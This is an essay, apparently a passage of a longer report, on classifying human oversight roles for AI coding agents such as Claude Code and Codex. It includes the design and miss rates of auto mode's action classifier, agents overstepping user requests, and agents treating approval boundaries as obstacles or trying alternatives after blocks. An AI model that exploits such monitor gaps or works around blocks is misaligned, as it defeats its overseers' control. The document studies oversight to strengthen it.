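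Reviewing an agent's finished work is a separate job from monitoring the agent as it works. A programmer who reviews the changes in the morning can be off duty overnight, provided that none take effect before she has read them. If the agent can update the live website before then, her review comes too late to stop a bad change.

If a developer hasn't answered one of the questions, the mode should have no category. Giving every unassigned duty to the user would reward developers for saying nothing. A cautious buyer can still treat such a mode as one she has to supervise.

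### State the domain

UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* reduce agent permissions to two questions: what the agent can touch and when it has to ask. The first concerns the domain and the second mostly the role. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate settings for them. Its sandbox limits which files and networks it can reach, and its approval policy determines when it pauses to ask. According to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), changing who reviews a request doesn't enlarge the sandbox.

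A company can narrow the domain further. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the company's staff must run Codex inside a sandbox. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

The domain should also include the kinds of task, which are harder to specify than files or websites. "Fixing bugs" could mean correcting a spelling mistake or rewriting the login system. A developer can clarify the limit by listing excluded tasks, such as changes to payments, and what the agent must be able to undo.

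On-call and off-duty modes should enforce their domains, as J3016 requires of Level 3 and 4 features, because nobody is watching for the agent to leave its domain. Instructions in a conversation aren't enough. In auto mode, if a user tells Claude not to push code to a shared server, the reviewer treats this as a limit. But Anthropic warns that the limit can disappear if the software shortens a long conversation and removes that message. A written rule that denies the action is more reliable.

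It also helps to distinguish "mode" from "domain". In its first edition, SAE International used "driving mode" for what it now calls the operational design domain, but it dropped the term because "driving mode" left out many of the domain's conditions.

### Have the developer declare the role

The developer has to declare who is supposed to respond to a failure, because a test can't determine that. "Developer" here means whoever decides the agent's tools, permissions and instructions, which may be the company that makes the agent or a customer that builds its own overnight service around it. If two people share the supervision, as a director and a checker might, the developer has to state each person's duties.

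The user also needs to learn her role at the right moment. Claude Code displays the current mode, for example "auto mode on". She can learn from this which checks apply, but not whether she may leave. She would learn both from a label like "Auto mode: you may leave, but review the changes before using them".

The advertising has to match the declaration, or many users will follow the advertising instead.

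### Use names instead of numbers

The draft scale names its roles without numbering them, because people tend to read numbers as a ranking, as they do with the SAE levels. Feng and colleagues number their roles, so a company could still advertise an "L5 agent". The draft also avoids the word "autonomous", as SAE International does, because some people use it only for full automation and others use it for any level of automation.

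If a standards body still wants numbers for databases or contracts, it should state that they represent only how much of the work the developer assigns to the system. It should not reuse the SAE numbers, because "person approves" has no SAE equivalent.

### One coding agent in five modes

The table classifies five ways of running Claude Code and lists the nearest Codex settings. Some of the Codex settings come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as it stood in May 2026.

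| Way of running it | Claude Code | Codex | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning only | Plan mode | Read-only sandbox, approvals off | Person shares the work |
| Approval of each action | Manual mode | Read-only sandbox, approvals on | Person approves |
| Automatic checking of actions | Auto mode | Auto-review | Depends on the domain |
| No checks | Bypass permissions mode | Full access | Person supervises, unless the agent is isolated |
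| Unattended overnight run | Non-interactive run | Non-interactive run, approvals off | Person off duty, if there is a safe stop |

In a **planning-only** role, an agent asked to fix a bug does part of the work by reading the code and writing a plan. The user checks the plan and decides how to carry out the rest. Claude Code normally blocks edits until she approves the plan. In terminal sessions where she has made bypass permissions mode available, it instructs Claude not to edit but doesn't block edits.

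A mode's name can mislead users about which actions need their approval. In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, the agent can edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there without asking. It asks only before using the internet or leaving the folder. Users won't necessarily see every change, and OpenAI's description of the mode doesn't specify whether they should watch the edits. A classification also needs a date and a version number, because the settings change. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had retired an approval policy called "untrusted" and removed a shortcut for unattended runs.

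The first time someone uses bypass permissions mode, Claude Code prompts her to accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks. No system has taken over the checking, so she has to supervise. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments, such as a container (a sealed-off part of a computer) without internet access. If the container holds nothing valuable and she can throw it away after a failure, the company that set up the container could reasonably declare that she doesn't have to supervise. The agent still runs without checks, but its domain is so narrow that its mistakes can't hurt anyone.

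**Unattended overnight run.** Anthropic gives the example of Nuro, whose research agents work overnight in auto mode and have finished code changes ready for review in the morning. In an ordinary session, auto mode goes back to asking the user after it repeatedly blocks the agent's actions. A non-interactive run often has nobody to ask, so Claude Code refuses the blocked action and keeps working. Refusing the action isn't a safe stop, because the agent may spend the night trying alternatives or leave a job half done. The company should add a time limit, keep all changes on a separate branch and end the run after repeated blocks. If it prefers to wake an engineer, that engineer is on call, and the company has to tell her how quickly to respond.

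### The hard case: auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the reviewer in auto mode a "substitute for a human approver". It is a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. An action goes through these steps, with some exceptions:

1. Claude Code applies any rules the user has set for allowing or denying particular actions.
2. It lets through actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder.
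3. It sends most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, to the classifier. As Anthropic first built it, the classifier makes a quick decision and reasons more carefully only if it suspects a problem.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets a prompt. If she approves the action, auto mode resumes.

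The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Neither the agent's arguments nor hostile text on a web page can therefore persuade it to approve an action. Codex's auto-review also uses a separate reviewer, because OpenAI reasons that an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

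The classifier looks for actions that are dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. It doesn't check whether the work is right. If Claude enters the wrong tax rate in a file in the project folder, the edit doesn't reach the classifier. Auto mode replaces the user's approvals, but it does only part of the checking a careful approver would do.

In most coding work, the agent's pause after repeated blocks is more like a Level 4 system's alert to a passenger than a Level 3 request to intervene. If the user doesn't answer, the agent just waits, and nothing bad happens in the meantime. She can safely ignore the prompt, so she is neither supervising nor on call.

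The pause is also a poor signal of failure. In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 mistaken blocks. It also let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. Missed actions don't count towards either limit, so a session without any blocks may still contain several serious mistakes. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In a later test it caught 89% of dangerous commands, far more than human testers did, but someone still has to deal with the commands it misses.

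Auto mode seems to fit no single category, because the user's duty depends on the task. Anthropic promotes it for leaving Claude to work for hours on large tasks, which suggests that the user is off duty. But Anthropic also warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes them approvers or supervisors for that work. Anthropic hasn't specified precisely which tasks need this review.

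A developer could settle this by declaring a category for each domain. These declarations are invented:

| | Coding on a separate branch | Moving data while a website is offline | Changing a live system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category | Person off duty | Person on call | Person supervises |
| Who catches what the classifier misses? | Whoever reviews the finished changes | Automatic checks that compare the old and new data | The user, as it happens |
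| What if the agent pauses? | It waits, and the branch stays as it is | The website stays offline until she responds | She takes over or restores the last working version |
| How long does she have? | No limit | 10 minutes | She should already be watching |
| What if nobody responds? | Nothing changes | The system restores the old data | The agent must not run without her |

In one small area of Claude Code, the user can already tell how long she has to respond and what will happen if she doesn't. If Claude tries to delete a critical folder in auto mode, the terminal displays a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody responds, Claude Code refuses the deletion and Claude continues with something else.

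In May 2026, Codex instead ended the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. This is closer to a safe stop than carrying on would be, but it doesn't repair anything the agent has left half done.

### A better model and a weaker agent

Suppose a user in Manual mode switches from a model that proposes a harmful command once in 50 requests to one that does so once in 500 (both figures are invented). Over 1,000 requests, she now has to catch two harmful commands instead of 20. But she doesn't know which two, so she still has to judge every request, and the category is still "person approves".

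A model's ability affects which modes a developer can sensibly offer. Claude Code doesn't let older models such as Claude Opus 4.5 use auto mode, much as J3016 specifies what a Level 3 system must be able to do. But a model that is good enough for auto mode can also run in Manual mode, where the user has to approve its actions.

A weak agent can belong in the category that gives people the fewest duties. Suppose a small model labels incoming bug reports every night but couldn't fix even the simplest of the bugs. It can only add one of six labels, and it leaves a report unlabelled if it isn't sure. If it crashes, the remaining reports stay as they were. Staff can correct a wrong label in seconds, so nobody needs to watch the model or be on call for it.

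### How legal duties could follow the roles

The EU's AI Act already divides responsibility for human oversight between the companies that provide high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that the people overseeing it during use can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

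These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and the later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary coding isn't on the list.

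The Act requires oversight to suit the system's "level of autonomy", but it doesn't define any levels. Role categories could help fill that gap. The table shows how the duties might apply to an agent that screens job applications. The Act doesn't use these categories, so the details are an inference.

| Category | What the provider would owe | What the employer would owe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person approves | Show the recruiter the application and the reason for each proposed rejection | Train her, and let her refuse a proposal without penalty |
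| Person supervises | Show what the agent is doing clearly enough for her to spot mistakes | Give her time to watch, and no competing work |
| Person on call | Detect problems, alert her and state how long she has | Make sure that someone qualified is always available |
| Person off duty | Stop safely without help | Assign someone else to oversee the system |

In the last row, the draft conflicts with the Act. The Act requires effective human oversight of a high-risk system while it is in use, so an employer probably couldn't leave the agent to reject applicants overnight with nobody responsible for overseeing it. The employer could let the recruiter go home and assign a colleague to monitor several such agents, somewhat like Germany's technical supervisor. That colleague would then need his own category and duties.

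### Signs of a badly written scale

- A better model moves a product up the scale, although its user's instructions haven't changed.
- The definitions describe only the agent, in phrases such as "handles complex projects". A user couldn't work out from them whether she may leave the room.
- A product has one category, although its users can switch modes.
- There is a "human in the loop", but the scale doesn't specify what that person has to look at, or when.
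- Adding a filter raises the category, even though nobody's duties have changed.
- A category has no stated domain, so "off duty" could cover both sorting bug reports and paying suppliers.
- Developers can claim something in between, such as "mostly unattended".
- Nothing covers a request that nobody answers, or a job that the agent leaves half finished.
- The top category reads like a goal.

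## Whether people can carry out the roles an agent scale gives them

A developer can give a user the role of approving an agent's actions, but that doesn't show the user will notice a bad one. Testing this requires planting known problems among ordinary work and counting how many of them users catch in time. It also requires counting the harmless actions users refuse, because a user who refused everything would catch every problem but get no work done.

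Usage records can't show whether people can carry out these roles. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but a user with that approval rate may have refused the only three dangerous requests in 100, or may have approved all three and refused three harmless ones.

### Approving each action

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with a planted problem. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's classifier.

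| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length.

This is strong evidence that people who click through a stream of prompts rarely stop a dangerous command. The sample is large, the testers didn't know what to look for, and drivers and others who watch for rare events also do badly. But if the vendor didn't choose the moment of the swap at random, part of the decline could reflect differences between testers who saw it early and those who saw it late.

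The 13.6% is a less reliable estimate for real users. The testers weren't working in their own code, so a bad command couldn't harm them, and an engineer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful than usual.

Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and published the result when it made auto mode the default. The test used clearly dangerous commands, which should be the easiest kind for auto mode to catch. The software developer Simon Willison found it easy to believe that auto mode beats constant approvals, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the commands through. He wanted independent confirmation of the related claim that auto mode protects against hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

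Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

In an independent experiment, people did much better as approvers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

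Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands, faced only 18 prompts, and saw an unwanted action more than a third of the time. Some of the "unwanted" actions were harmless. For example, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Together, the two experiments suggest that approval works better when prompts are few, readable and often matter, unlike in most coding sessions.

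Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. Many users give up the role of approver altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic, and users in that mode usually have to supervise the agent instead.

### Approving plans

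Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. A plan is about what to do, which users know more about than the commands that carry it out. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of planning decisions but only 20% of execution decisions.

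A high rejection rate shows that users are engaged, but not that they reject the right plans. A user may reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind, then approve a flawed one that reads well.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this duty more directly by having 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, and varying whether they took part in the planning and the execution. Users who took part in planning could repair flawed plans, but they sometimes made good ones worse. Plausible but wrong plans also misled them into trusting the agent. A developer who wants to rely on plan approval therefore has to test both whether users fix bad plans and whether they leave good ones alone.

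Even careful review of a plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes later in carrying it out. An agent can follow an approved plan to "update the customer records" and still overwrite the wrong column.

### Watching and stepping in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that experienced users give Claude Code more freedom but also interrupt it more often:

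| | Newer users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions in which every action runs without approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a user's message and stopping. Both figures can rise if users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. If Claude is about to edit the wrong file, a new user can refuse the edit when prompted, but an experienced user who has turned the prompts off has to notice the mistake and interrupt.

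Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but interruptions could also rise without users watching more closely, because interrupting is the only way left to stop a bad action. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Since these are averages, the people who let everything run may not be the ones who interrupt.

Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in about 32% of interruptions, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% share holds for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct Claude in roughly 3 of every 100 turns. The study doesn't include a count of the mistakes they let pass, so it can't show how well they supervise.

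Supervising an agent is also unpleasant. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work to catch its mistakes, but this often felt like wasted time, and most found its running log hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Watching does sometimes help, as when one participant caught an agent looking in the wrong folder.

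### Coming back to the work

A person who is on call or reviews the finished work has to understand something she didn't see happen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest evidence on how long this takes. Twelve employees of a technology company imagined that they had asked a web-browsing agent a question and were returning to its answer. They could read the agent's log, look at its screenshots and search the web themselves, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

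Participants took just under four minutes on average and judged 73% of the answers correctly. Half of the answers were right, and participants accepted nearly all of those, but the reported averages imply that they caught only 13 of the 24 wrong ones.

Someone on call who is brought in halfway through a data migration would face a harder task than these participants, who only had to decide whether an answer was right. The person on call also has to decide what to do and then do it. Four minutes is therefore probably optimistic for such work, and a developer who promises that ten minutes is enough should test that claim. One participant in an earlier part of the research said that after missing a point in the agent's work, "it's hard for me to go back".

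Most of the requests that users answer today are easier than repairing a half-finished job. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code stops by itself, the most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Answering such questions well doesn't show that a user could take over when the agent fails partway through a task.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find mistakes in an agent's code before handing it over. The 36 participants each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of them, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

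Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. They had usually tried to check the code, but often by rerunning the example they already had, which couldn't expose the defect. A useful test would have been to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix it, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

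A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

Programming skill helped people fix the hidden defects, but experience with agents made no measurable difference. Self-described beginners in Python fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. Anthropic similarly found that when sessions ran into trouble, experts in the task recovered to a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. A scale that requires a "qualified" person on call should therefore define "qualified" to include knowledge of the work, not just of the agent.

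### Testing each duty separately

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers oversee agents in at least four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning together, monitoring in real time and reviewing afterwards. Someone may be good at one of these and bad at another, so evidence about one duty doesn't establish how well people perform the rest. For example, Anthropic's experiment gives good reason to doubt that users can approve every command, but it doesn't show whether they can respond to a clear alert.

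The table suggests a test for each duty. The tests are a proposal based on the studies above.

| Duty | What to plant | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve each action | A few harmful requests, early and late in a long session | Harmful requests refused, and harmless ones refused by mistake |
| Approve a plan | Flawed plans that read well, mixed with sound ones | Flaws repaired, and sound plans made worse |
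| Supervise | A mistake in the middle of work that is going well, with no alert | Mistakes stopped before they do harm |
| Answer requests on call | A failure that needs a decision, while the person is busy with something else | Time until she acts correctly, especially for the slowest people |
| Review finished work | Defects that pass the automatic checks | Defects found and fixed, and confidence in the ones missed |

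The test participants should be the people who will have the duty, and they should work on material they care about. A developer should also repeat the test after people have used the agent for some months, since trust builds with use.

### Redesigning the role or moving the duty

If people perform a role badly, the developer can make it easier. The agent could ask for approval only when an action is hard to undo, and describe the consequence instead of the command. It could also list the requirements that no automatic check has covered, which would have helped with the refunds. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) concluded that warnings work best when they interrupt people and are easy to verify.

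However, redesigns can fail. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but the averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, the same number as with the old display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the old display. Pu and colleagues gave 16 people a side assistant that pointed out the agent's decisions while the agent worked. The assistant kept them involved but increased their mental workload.

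Yan tested a more ambitious redesign, in which people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The share of the assistant's overreaching actions that this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that approved each action. They had chosen "ask me" for 81% of their rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. They felt as much in control as the other participants, so developers shouldn't take users' satisfaction as evidence that a role works.

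The other response is to give the duty to the system, as auto mode does with approvals. The system then has to pass the same test as the person, and someone has to be responsible for what it misses. Keeping a person as a second approver may add little protection. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Those refusals would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

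Detecting unwanted actions can lose much of its benefit if the system then leaves the decision to the user. In another of Yan's groups, a model reviewed the actions and referred all seven unwanted ones to the participant, but participants approved 46% of them. A developer who trusts a system to recognise a type of dangerous action should consider letting it refuse those actions outright, with a deliberate way for the user to overrule it.

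Moving the duty to the system makes most sense when the system does better than people on the same cases and its misses are easy to undo. It makes less sense when only someone who knows what the user wanted could spot a mistake, such as a wrong tax rate. The evidence also has to come from the kind of work the system will be used for. Anthropic's figures are for Claude Code, but in October 2026 the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, where people may be doing very different work.

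The 1,053-tester experiment is also a good reason not to rely on ordinary permission prompts for the high-stakes changes that Anthropic advises users to review themselves. A company that follows the advice should choose a reviewer who knows the system, give her few changes to review and enough time to review them, and occasionally plant a harmless test change to see whether she catches it.
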